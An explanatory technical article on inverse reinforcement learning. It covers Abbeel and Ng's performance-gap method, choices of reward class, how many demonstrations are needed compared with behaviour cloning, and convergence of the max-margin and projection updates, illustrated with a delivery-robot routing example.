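# Learning a reward function from expert demonstrations by minimising the performance gap between expert and learner

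## The problem: a goal that is shown but not written down

Reinforcement learning trains a program or a robot by trial and error. A designer supplies a reward, a numerical score for what happens at each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would account for it. One family of methods does this by comparing an expert with a learner. The algorithm finds the candidate reward that puts the expert furthest ahead of the learner, trains the learner on that reward, and repeats until no candidate puts the expert noticeably ahead.

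Researchers usually learn a reward from demonstrations because many tasks are easier to perform than to score. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward for driving needs a weight for each of these, and the weights have to settle every trade-off between them. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify those weights with any confidence. In practice, they reported, engineers tweak a reward by hand until the robot behaves acceptably, which is much more work than demonstrating the task.

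Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the general problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to acquire skills from experts and to work out what reward a natural system is optimising. Because many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, they preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible. The performance-gap method, introduced four years later, grew out of that preference. Economists have long worked on a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application that they know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved global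 route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

A much smaller routing problem shows how the method works. Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip per episode (one complete run of the task), and each trip is scored on speed and distance from pedestrians, in that order. Route A cuts through a crowded square and scores (1, 0), because it is as fast as possible but keeps no distance from people. Route B, the ring road, scores (0, 1), and route C, a side street, scores (0.7, 0.7). The operator cares equally about speed and distance, so the weights are (0.5, 0.5), but has never written them down. With these weights, A is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and B is also worth 0.5. C is worth 0.7, and it is the route the expert takes when steering the robot by hand.

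Guessing the weights would be risky even here. If an engineer guessed (0.8, 0.2), A would be worth 0.8 and C would still be worth 0.7, so the robot would drive through the square.

### Definitions

The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert is the policy that produced the demonstrations, and the learner is the policy being trained. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions. In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown.

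The return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over everything random, and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. Papers on tasks with a fixed last step often omit the discount, and the robot example doesn't need one because the whole trip counts as a single choice.

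Features are the measurable quantities that a candidate reward combines, such as speed and distance from pedestrians. The list of feature values for state s and action a is φ(s, a). A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where w is the list of weights. This form is popular because people usually find it much easier to say which features matter than to state the reward itself, as Syed and Schapire (2007) argue in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*.

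The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the average totals of each feature that the policy collects, with the same discount as the return. They matter because of a short calculation. Substitute the linear reward into the definition of return:

J(π, r) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be moved outside both the sum and the average, leaving the feature expectations μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return under every choice of weights, even if they act differently from moment to moment. One measurement of μ(π) is also enough to calculate a policy's return under every candidate linear reward.

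When the reward is not linear in a small set of features, the return can be computed from the occupancy measure instead of feature expectations. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted if the return is discounted. The return is the sum of each pair's reward times its frequency, which *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) writes as an inner product of reward and occupancy measure. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the feature expectations and the occupancy measure are the same list of numbers.

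### The performance gap and its worst case

The performance gap is the expert's return minus the learner's return under the same reward, J(expert, r) − J(learner, r). The gap that ultimately matters is the one under the true reward, the unknown reward that someone will use to judge both policies. For the robot, that gap is 0.2 on each of routes A and B, and 0 on route C.

The learner does not know the weights (0.5, 0.5), so it cannot compute these three numbers, but it can compute the gap under any candidate weights. Let the reward class, the set of candidates, be all pairs of non-negative weights that sum to 1. If the learner takes A, its gap under weights (w₁, w₂) is (0.7 − 1)w₁ + (0.7 − 0)w₂. The gap ranges from −0.3, when only speed counts and the learner beats the expert, to 0.7, when only distance counts.

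| Learner's policy | Feature expectations | Gap under the true weights | Largest gap over all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.7, at weights (0, 1) |
| Route B | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.7, at weights (1, 0) |
| A or B by coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2, at every weighting |
| Route C | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0, at every weighting |

The objective is to make the last column as small as possible:

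minimise over policies the maximum over rewards of [ J(expert, r) − J(learner, r) ]

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) treats this problem as a game between two players. One chooses a policy, and the other chooses the reward function under which that policy falls furthest short of the expert. The paper's stated aim is to perform as well as the expert "no matter the true reward function".

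If the true reward belongs to the reward class (that is, if it is realisable), the true gap is one of the gaps over which the maximum is taken, so it cannot exceed that maximum. A learner whose largest gap is 0.05 is therefore at most 0.05 worse than the expert under the true reward, even if nobody knows which candidate is the true one. Abbeel and Ng give a geometric version of this bound for linear rewards. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, no weight vector of length at most 1 can make their returns differ by more than ε. The coin-toss policy in the table is about 0.28 away from route C, so it can lose at most about 0.28 under any such weights, and it loses 0.2 under the true ones.

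Averaging the gap over the candidates would be less pessimistic than using the worst case, but it requires someone to say how likely each candidate is, which is close to the knowledge that was missing in the first place. An average can also hide a large loss. With all weightings equally likely, route A and the coin toss both have an average gap of 0.2, yet A loses 0.7 if only pedestrians matter. Syed and Schapire argue that planning for the worst weights is appropriate because the true weights are unknown. The guarantee is relative to the expert, so if the expert is poor, a learner with a small gap can be nearly as poor.

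### Why not just copy the actions?

Behaviour cloning skips the reward and uses supervised learning to predict the expert's actions from states, without access to the environment. If the cloned policy makes a small mistake, it can land in a state the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy and may err again. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, proved that with an average error of ε per step over T steps, purely offline methods can fall behind the expert by an amount of order εT², compared with εT for methods that match rewards on the learner's own runs. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 compared with 0.1, up to constants. A 2024 result by Foster and colleagues, cited by Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, weakens this argument against cloning. When the learner can accurately represent the expert's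 policy, cloning loses its apparent disadvantage against methods that query the expert during training. A stronger reason to learn a reward is probably that it is often simpler than the behaviour it produces and applies in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction and can fail at one the expert never reached, whereas a learned preference for fast roads with few stop signs still applies there. In a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, Abbeel and Ng's method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than a learner that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one. Unlike cloning, these methods require the learner to practise in the real environment or a simulator.

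### The procedure in order

Abbeel and Ng's version of the loop, with the robot's reward class in place of theirs, goes as follows.

1. Choose the features and the reward class.
2. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging the feature totals over the demonstrations. Every recorded trip takes C, so the estimate is (0.7, 0.7), and this gives the expert's return under every candidate at once.
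3. Start with any policy, say route A, and measure its feature expectations.
4. Find the candidate reward under which the expert leads all the policies found so far by the widest margin, counting the margin over the best of them.
5. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
6. Otherwise train a best response, which is the policy with the highest return under the current reward, measure its feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 4.
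7. After stopping, select a policy from the collection, or a mixture of several.

On the first pass the collection holds only A, and the widest margin is 0.7, at weights (0, 1), which reward distance alone. The best response to that reward is B. On the second pass the expert has to lead both A and B. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) put it 0.2 ahead of each, and any other weights narrow one of the two leads. The best response is now C. On the third pass no candidate puts the expert ahead of all three routes, so the loop stops.

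Step 4 compares the expert with the whole collection because comparing it with B alone would make the robot switch between A and B forever. Against B alone, the worst reward is (1, 0), and the best response to that reward is A. Most methods in the field also alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy, but they differ in how they do each update.

Step 7 is needed because when the loop stops, it guarantees only that for each candidate reward, at least one policy in the collection performs within the tolerance of the expert. That policy may differ from one reward to another. Abbeel and Ng offer two solutions. A person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the algorithm can compute the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. This mixture performs close to the expert under all the candidate rewards, so no one has to pick a policy by hand.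 A robot following the mixture draws one policy at random at the start of each trip and uses that policy for the whole trip.

### Matching the expert and recovering the reward

In this run, the last reward the algorithm trained on, (0.5, 0.5), is the true one only by luck. If the operator's weights had been (0.6, 0.4), route C would still have been worth 0.7, against 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The expert would still have taken C, so the demonstrations would have been identical. The algorithm would again have ended on (0.5, 0.5), and the learner would have matched the expert perfectly despite training on the wrong reward.

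These are two separate achievements, and the performance gap measures only the first. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations and that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise use separate error measures for how far the learner's behaviour departs from the expert's and how far the estimated reward parameters lie from a reference value. Which achievement matters depends on what the reward is for. A robot that will only ever drive these three routes just needs to take C. Someone who wants to reuse the reward in another town, or to read it as an account of what the operator cares about, needs the second as well. Ng and Russell describe the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in explaining their work. That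 description holds if the reward is correct.

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows how far a learned reward can be from the demonstrator's goal, even when the learner's behaviour matches. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each recording. There was no true reward with which to score the learner, so they compared feature expectations and watched it drive. In the careful style, the demonstrator spent 59.8 per cent of the time in the right lane and the learner 60.4 per cent, with almost no collisions by either. The learned weights also made sense, with a negative weight on collisions and a positive one on the right lane. In another style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into those in that lane. The learner reproduced this closely, colliding 5.4 per cent of the time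 against the demonstrator's 6.0, but its weight on collisions was +0.0094, which, taken literally, is a small reward for crashing.

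## Choosing the candidate rewards and the number of demonstrations

A small performance gap guarantees that the learner does not do much worse than the expert, but only under the rewards that the algorithm searches. The guarantee therefore depends on which candidates the designer chooses. So far, the delivery robot's reward class has been every pair of non-negative weights that sum to 1. This leaves out the rewards of an operator who dislikes speed, for instance, or one who cares about noise. The designer can add such rewards, but a larger class needs more demonstrations, because the algorithm estimates the expert's return by averaging over a finite number of recorded trips, and the estimate has to be accurate under every candidate at once. Adding candidates makes it more likely that one of them rewards a chance feature of the recorded trips, which the learner then trains to reproduce.

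If the class of candidate rewards contains only one reward, the learner needs no demonstrations, because the designer has already specified the goal and ordinary reinforcement learning can optimise it. If the class contains every possible reward, the learner can close the performance gap only by visiting each state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. Practical classes lie between these extremes.

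### Four reward classes and the distances they measure

Whatever the class, the largest gap over its members measures how far apart the expert and the learner are. Different classes give different distances.

Abbeel and Ng search all weight vectors of length at most 1, which form a ball around the origin. The vector of length 1 that points from the learner's feature expectations towards the expert's gives the largest performance gap, which equals the straight-line distance between the two. The ball also contains the opposite of every vector in it, so it suits a designer who does not know whether a feature is good or bad.

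Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows the sign of each weight, and use the simplex, the same kind of class as in the robot example. The worst weights then put everything on the feature where the learner is furthest behind the expert, so the largest gap is the shortfall on that feature. Knowing the signs allows the learner to do better than the expert. Suppose that after the demonstrations the city opens a cycle path that scores (0.9, 0.9). A robot that takes it beats the expert by 0.2 under every weighting on the simplex. Under the ball, the same robot has a gap of 0.28, at weights of about (−0.71, −0.71), which reward it for being slow and close to pedestrians. An algorithm that searches the ball would therefore steer the robot back to the side street.

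A third option is to drop features and allow any reward between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair. The worst candidate gives 1 to every pair that the expert visits more often than the learner, and 0 to the rest. For a single choice, such as the robot's route, the largest gap is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outcomes. This distance ignores how similar the outcomes are, so a parallel street ten metres from the side street counts as just as different from it as the crowded square does.

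Input-Lipschitz rewards take nearness into account. They can have any shape, but they cannot change faster than a fixed rate, the Lipschitz constant, as the state and action change. (A Lipschitz constant in the reward's parameters is a different quantity, which matters when the algorithm updates the reward.) With a constant of 1 per metre, the rewards of two paths ten centimetres apart can differ by at most 0.1 per step. The largest gap is then the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the learner's visits would have to move to match the expert's. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that limits the size of the function as well as its slope. The weakness of this class is that a small constant excludes rewards that change sharply, and some tasks need them,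 since a wheel just over the kerb can be far worse than one just short of it.

The table gives the largest gap for two learners when the expert always takes route C. For the Lipschitz row, a route's position is its pair of scores.

| Reward class | What the largest gap measures | A or B by coin toss | C on nine trips in ten, otherwise A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the simplex | Largest shortfall on one feature | 0.20 | 0.07 |
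| Weights in the Euclidean ball | Straight-line distance between feature expectations | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Input-Lipschitz, constant 1 | Wasserstein distance | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Any reward from 0 to 1 | Total variation distance | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The coin toss looks much worse under the Lipschitz class than under the ball because a Lipschitz reward can peak at C and fall away on both sides, while the ball's linear rewards cannot strongly prefer C to both A and B.

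### Matching rewards or matching values

The candidates so far have been rewards, which score one step at a time. Swamy and colleagues separate methods that match these from methods that match value functions. A value function Q(s, a) is the total reward that a policy can expect after taking action a in state s and then continuing as usual. If Q is the learner's own value function, a standard identity rewrites the performance gap:

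J(expert, r) − J(learner, r) = E[ Σₜ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ, learner's action in sₜ) ]

Because the average is over the expert's trips, a designer can search for the worst Q using only the demonstrations, without letting the learner practise. The drawback is that the class of value functions is large. If each reward is at most 1, a value function over T steps can be as large as T, and it depends on the environment's dynamics and the learner's later choices as well as the goal. When these functions are rescaled to the range of a reward, a mismatch of ε corresponds to an error of order εT at each step and εT² over the trip, which is the quadratic growth that offline methods face.

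Another method scores the learner's trajectories with the expert's value function. It needs an expert who can say, during training, what they would do in any state the learner reaches. The error is then of order εT times the largest loss in total reward that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards.

Matching rewards requires practice but no further help from the expert. It also accounts for where a policy ends up. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, a learner that steps off a cliff at the start stays at the bottom for the rest of the trip. A candidate reward can penalise each of those steps, so the gap includes the whole loss and the error grows only as εT.

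### When the true reward is outside the class

All of these guarantees assume that the true reward is realisable. If it instead equals w·φ(s, a) plus a residual that no choice of weights can reproduce, the true gap is the gap under w plus the difference between the expert's and the learner's total discounted residuals. If the residual always lies between −c and c, each total is at most c/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so the true gap exceeds the algorithm's largest gap by at most 2c/(1 − γ). Abbeel and Ng state the result without the constant, as a loss proportional to the largest residual.

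If the robot's operator also cares about noise, and noise changes the value of any route by at most 0.05, the extra loss is at most 0.1, which would be tolerable. But the bound depends on the worst residual, so leaving out a very important feature, a common source of failure, makes c so large that the guarantee is useless.

Recovering the reward has a similar drawback. Kamoutsi and colleagues build candidate costs (rewards with the sign reversed) from a fixed set of basis functions, and use a second set to represent the value function. Their error bound grows with the distance from the true cost to the nearest candidate, plus the corresponding distance for the optimal value function. Both distances include differences in slope as well as value, so an approximation with roughly the right values but the wrong slopes can still give a poor bound.

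### How many demonstrations the guarantee requires

Abbeel and Ng derive their sample bound from two standard inequalities. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ) brings it back to the range from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent measurements in this range can stray from the true mean. For a single feature,

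P( (1 − γ) · |estimate − true value| > τ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mτ²)

The estimate has to be good for all k features at once. By the union bound, the chance that it fails for at least one feature is at most the sum of the chances for each feature, which is at most 2k exp(−2mτ²).

Now set τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). If every feature is within ε/(2√k) of its true value, the whole list is within √k · ε/(2√k) = ε/2 in straight-line distance. The other half of the tolerance covers the loop, which stops once the learner is within ε/2 of the estimate. The learner is then within ε of the expert. Requiring the failure chance to be at most δ and solving for m gives

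m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where log is the natural logarithm. The robot has k = 2 features, and γ = 0 because the trip is a single choice. To be 95 per cent sure (δ = 0.05) of losing at most ε = 0.1, the expert has to make 400 × log 80, or about 1,753 trips. Halving ε raises this to about 7,000. Cutting δ to a tenth raises it only to about 2,674.

The factor k outside the logarithm comes from the choice of candidate reward class. Abbeel and Ng assume true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, but their algorithm searches the larger Euclidean ball, where the absolute values can sum to as much as √k. On the simplex, it is enough to estimate each feature's expectation to within ε/2. The same argument gives m ≥ 2/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ), which is 877 trips for the robot. With 64 features, the ball requires 64 times as many demonstrations as the simplex.

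For a finite list of N candidate rewards, the union bound is over the candidates instead of the features. The number of demonstrations needed grows with log N, so squaring N roughly doubles it. For an infinite class, the covering number replaces N. This is the size of the smallest list that contains a match within ε for every reward in the class. The covering number can still be very large for rewards that are Lipschitz in the state and action, because its logarithm grows roughly as 1/ε raised to the total number of state and action dimensions.

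### What worst-case bounds hide

Because the robot's expert always takes route C, one recorded trip gives the exact feature expectations, and the other 1,752 repeat it. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each measurement, so its bound must also hold for the most variable expert possible, whose feature totals are 0 on half the trips and 1 on the other half.

Someone who didn't know the expert's habits could not safely stop after one trip, but wouldn't need the 1,753 trips that the general formula requires to get within 0.05. If an expert leaves C on more than one trip in twenty, the chance of seeing 59 trips in a row on C is below 5 per cent. After 59 such trips, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the expert leaves C on at most one trip in twenty. Every pair of scores between 0 and 1 is within 0.99 of (0.7, 0.7), so in that case the estimate is off by less than 0.05.

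Worst-case reasoning has also misled people about behaviour cloning. In a well-known example from Ross and Bagnell (2010), a small prediction error lowers a cloned policy's performance by an amount that grows with the square of the trip length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that cloning matches the expert exactly on this example after a single demonstration.

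Similarly, in simulated walking tasks of 1,000 steps, generative adversarial imitation, which uses a neural network as the reward, can nearly match the expert after one demonstration, while cloning cannot. The standard bound for Abbeel and Ng's method, when every state-action pair has its own feature, is of order T√(number of pairs / m). With fewer demonstrations than pairs, this bound exceeds T, the largest possible loss, so it can't explain the result.

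In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) use the structure of the task to explain why the gap may not grow with the number of steps T. In a walking task, a wrong step makes the walker fall, and it earns no further reward. A learner that matches the expert's later visits has to stay upright, which constrains what it does even in states that the demonstrations never reached. For a simplified class of such tasks, they prove that matching in total variation with m demonstrations leaves a gap of order min(1, √(number of states / m)), whatever the value of T. They also construct tasks in which the learner can never leave the state it starts in. Later steps then carry no information about earlier ones, and the gap grows in proportion to T. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on the task as well as on the reward class.

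Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment also needed far fewer demonstrations than the bound. They divided the grid's 16,384 cells into 64 square regions and gave each region a 10 per cent chance of carrying a positive reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of moves failed and sent it in a random direction. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, the bound is about 100,000 demonstrations. The algorithm needed only a few, and fewer still when the researchers told it which regions carried rewards but not the size of each reward.

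The comparison was a weak test of cloning. One cloning method acted at random in any cell missing from the demonstrations. Two others used a single rule for each region, and no policy of that form could match the expert. The learner's policies came from an exact planner that was given the grid's dynamics, so the experiment measured how many demonstrations the learner needed but not how much practice. The learner's 64 features also matched the true reward exactly.

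### The comparison with behaviour cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give cloning a much better guarantee than earlier work did. They analyse cloning with the log loss, which penalises the learner by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's recorded action. Their main results assume a finite policy class that contains the expert's policy. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

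J(expert, r) − J(learner, r) ≤ 8R · log(2P/δ) / m

where R is the largest possible total reward and P is the number of policies in the class. The length of the trip does not appear separately. To see why, imagine the expert and the learner starting in the same state and meeting the same chance events. They stay together until they first choose different actions. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same on the expert's trips as on the learner's, and a disagreement costs at most R, however many mistakes follow it. Cloning can reduce this chance using the expert's trips alone.

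For the robot, with three possible routes and R = 1, the formula gives 383 trips at the same ε and δ as before. That is well below 1,753, although part of the reduction comes from assuming that the expert never varies.

If the expert sometimes acts at random, the main term becomes √(σ² log(P/δ)/m), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the return. Halving the error then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues also prove lower bounds that apply to every imitation method, including those that let the learner practise or question the expert. With a deterministic expert and rewards of up to 1 per step, the expected loss is at least of order T/m on some problems with only two states and two candidate policies. With a random expert, it can be of order √(σ²/m). No method can therefore improve on cloning across all problems in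 which the learner can represent the expert. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, they gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. The loss did not grow significantly with the length of the task after they scaled the total reward to a fixed range.

The quadratic growth returns if the policy has a separate rule for every time step, because log P then grows with T. Cloning's loss in that setting is of order T²/m times the number of states. When the expert is deterministic and the learner knows the dynamics, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) reduces the T² factor to T^1.5. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that no algorithm can reduce it below T. Rajaraman and colleagues find that knowing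 that the expert is optimal also helps. In problems with three states and a reward only at the end, the loss can then fall as 1/m, whereas without that knowledge no algorithm can guarantee a loss as low as √T/m.

### When learning a reward saves demonstrations

Learning a reward reduces the number of demonstrations needed when the reward is much simpler than the behaviour and the learner can practise easily. The reduction is small when the policy is simple and consistent but the environment is unpredictable.

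Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) make this comparison precise in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their algorithm updates the reward from the demonstrations, learns a model of the dynamics from the learner's own trips, and plans with both. The table gives the main term in the number of demonstrations, without constants or logarithms of smaller quantities, assuming a total reward between 0 and 1. P is again the number of policies, N is the covering number of the reward class, and σ² is the relevant variance for each method.

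| Expert | Dynamics | Behaviour cloning | Learning a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random or deterministic | σ² log P / ε² | σ² log N / ε² |
| Deterministic | Random | log P / ε | σ² log N / ε² |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | log P / ε | log N / ε |

The middle row is the bad case for learning a reward. Suppose the robot's side street, route C, scores (1, 1) on seven days in ten and (0, 0) on the others, when a lorry blocks it. The average is still (0.7, 0.7). A cloner trained on one demonstration of the expert taking C will take C. But if that demonstration falls on a lorry day, the reward-learning algorithm estimates the expert's feature expectations as (0, 0). Route A scores at least as well as this estimate under every weighting on the simplex, so the loop stops at once and the robot takes A, through the square. Estimating the expert's average for each feature to within 0.05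 with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 320 trips.

The robot can partly remedy this by practising. After seeing the expert choose C, it can drive C itself many times and average the scores without another demonstration. Xu and colleagues explain that the improvement from T² to T^1.5 also comes from estimating the expert's visits more accurately.

Abbeel and Ng's grid also falls in the middle row because its expert is deterministic and its moves are unreliable, yet learning a reward did well there. For a cloner that can choose any of four moves in each of 16,384 cells, log P is about 22,700. For a reward with 64 weights, each specified to one of a hundred levels, log N is about 295. The variance of a return between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so at ε = 0.1 the table gives up to 7,400 demonstrations for learning a reward and 227,000 for cloning. At ε = 0.001 it gives up to 74 million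 for learning a reward and 23 million for cloning, so the guarantee for cloning requires fewer. Either method may need far fewer demonstrations in practice than these guarantees require, but the comparison shows that a simple reward helps most when the tolerance is moderate.

Li and colleagues also prove that with a stochastic expert, every method needs at least of order σ²/ε² demonstrations, however much the learner practises. Their own upper bound is larger by a factor of log N. In most earlier bounds for reward learning, the error likewise falls only as 1/√m, although Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain a faster rate for linear rewards by adding entropy regularisation. In Li and colleagues' tests on a simulated humanoid, the expert scored 5,885, cloning 343 and their method 5,816. On a simpler hopping robot, the difference between the methods was much smaller, with the expert scoring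 3,609, cloning 2,857 and their method 3,451.

Viano and colleagues describe another reason to expect rewards to be simpler than policies, based on a result by Joshi and colleagues (2026) for problems with a single decision and an optimal expert. Anyone with a list of candidate policies can turn it into a list of rewards of at most the same length, by replacing each policy with a reward that gives 1 to each action the policy might take and 0 to the others. But turning a list of rewards into a list of policies can make it far longer, because an expert can break ties between equally good actions in any way, so even a short list of rewards can be compatible with a vast number of policies. A cloner has to learn how the expert breaks ties, even though this has no effect on the return.

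With more than one decision, however, a small reward class is not enough to make the problem easy. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems in which the class contains only the true reward. The learner still needs a number of either practice trips or expert answers proportional to the number of states divided by ε, because the reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. Li and colleagues' learner needs no demonstrations when the class has one member, but it has to find those actions by practising.

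Viano and colleagues instead learn the expert's value function, which does contain this information. This works if the expert answers questions about states the learner reaches, and the number of questions then depends on the number of candidate value functions instead of the number of policies. It fails with recorded demonstrations alone, because the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of states even when there are only two candidate value functions.

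Their experiments also show where cloning's guarantee stops applying. The experts were networks with 64 neurons per layer, and the offline learners had ten demonstrations each. Cloning did well in all four tasks when the learner's network was the same size as the expert's, but got worse as the learner's network shrank and could no longer represent the expert's policy. The value-based learner, which could query the expert, still performed well with two neurons per layer.

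## Updating the reward when the problem is convex

With enough demonstrations, the expert's feature expectations can be estimated to within a small error. The next step is to choose the reward for each round of training. For linear rewards, several simple update rules provably lead to a mixture of policies that performs about as well as the expert, and the proofs also bound the number of rounds. These proofs all rely on convexity. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and a loss is convex if its graph between any two points never lies above the straight line joining them.

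Let μE be the expert's feature expectations and μᵢ those of the policy trained in round i. The performance gap under weights w is then w·(μE − μᵢ).

### The max-margin and projection updates

Abbeel and Ng give two updates. The max-margin update is the search for the widest margin from the robot's first run, written here with t for the margin:

maximise t, subject to w·μE ≥ w·μⱼ + t for every earlier policy j, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

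Here ‖w‖ is the straight-line length of w. A support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two groups of points, solves the same problem, so existing software can do this step.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations. Mixtures of policies lie between these points, so the mixtures of all the earlier policies fill a convex region. The largest margin equals the distance d from the expert's point, μE, to the nearest point of that region, and the best weights are the vector of length 1 pointing from that nearest point towards μE. No other weights can give a larger margin, because a reward that puts the expert ahead of every earlier policy by t also puts it ahead of every mixture by at least t, including the nearest one. Weights of length 1 cannot turn a distance of d into a gap larger than d, so t is at most d.

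The robot starts with route A, which is √(0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.762 away from the expert. The best weights are about (−0.39, 0.92), and the best response to them is B. The mixture of A and B nearest the expert is the coin toss at (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.283 away. The next weights are therefore about (0.71, 0.71), and the best response is C. The third margin is 0. The earlier run, with weights on the simplex, had different margins but found the same three routes in the same order.

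The projection update needs no solver. It keeps a single point p, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. Each time the algorithm trains a new policy, with feature expectations μ, it does the following.

1. Draw the line through p and μ.
2. Move p to the point on this line that is closest to μE. In symbols, p becomes p + λ(μ − p), with λ = (μ − p)·(μE − p) / ‖μ − p‖².
3. Use μE − p as the new weights. Their length is the remaining distance, and the algorithm stops if this is below the tolerance.

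For the robot, p moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) when the algorithm finds B, and then to (0.7, 0.7) when it finds C. The two updates give the same result here because there are so few policies. With more policies, the max-margin update can change the weights on all of them, while the projection update can only blend the newest policy into the existing mixture. This difference seems to matter little in practice. When Abbeel and Ng compared the two updates on their grid task, averaging over 40 runs, both converged at similar speeds, with the projection update slightly faster.

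With k features, any point in the region can be written as a mixture of at most k + 1 of the policies, so with either method, someone inspecting the results by hand needs to look at no more than k + 1 policies.

### Why the distance shrinks

Suppose the current mixture is at p, and let e = μE − p be the arrow from it to the expert. The algorithm trains a best response to the reward with weights e. Let x = μ − p be the arrow from p to this new policy. Since the learner could have behaved exactly as the expert does, the best response scores at least as well as the expert under these weights, which means that x·e ≥ e·e. Geometrically, the new policy lies on or beyond the plane that passes through the expert's point at right angles to e. The line from p to the new policy must then pass closer to the expert than p does. By Pythagoras,

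new distance² = ‖e‖² − (x·e)² / ‖x‖² ≤ ‖e‖² (1 − ‖e‖² / ‖x‖²)

Each feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so all the points lie in a cube and ‖x‖ is at most the cube's diagonal, √k/(1 − γ). As long as the distance is above ε, each round therefore multiplies it by at most √(1 − (1 − γ)²ε²/k). It starts no larger than the diagonal, so it falls to ε within

2k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( √k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

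rounds. This is Abbeel and Ng's bound of O(k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε))), with the constant written out. The argument covers the max-margin update too, because the nearest point of the whole region is at least as close as the nearest point on one line through it.

For the robot with ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1,060 rounds, though two best responses were enough. The formula uses the rate of shrinkage at distance ε for every round, but the distance shrinks faster when it is larger, so the bound is easy to tighten. Let a be the squared distance divided by the squared diagonal. By the inequality above, a falls to at most a(1 − a) in each round, so 1/a grows by at least 1. After i rounds the distance is at most √k/((1 − γ)√(i + 1)), so k/((1 − γ)ε)² rounds suffice. This bound has no logarithm and gives 200 rounds for the robot.

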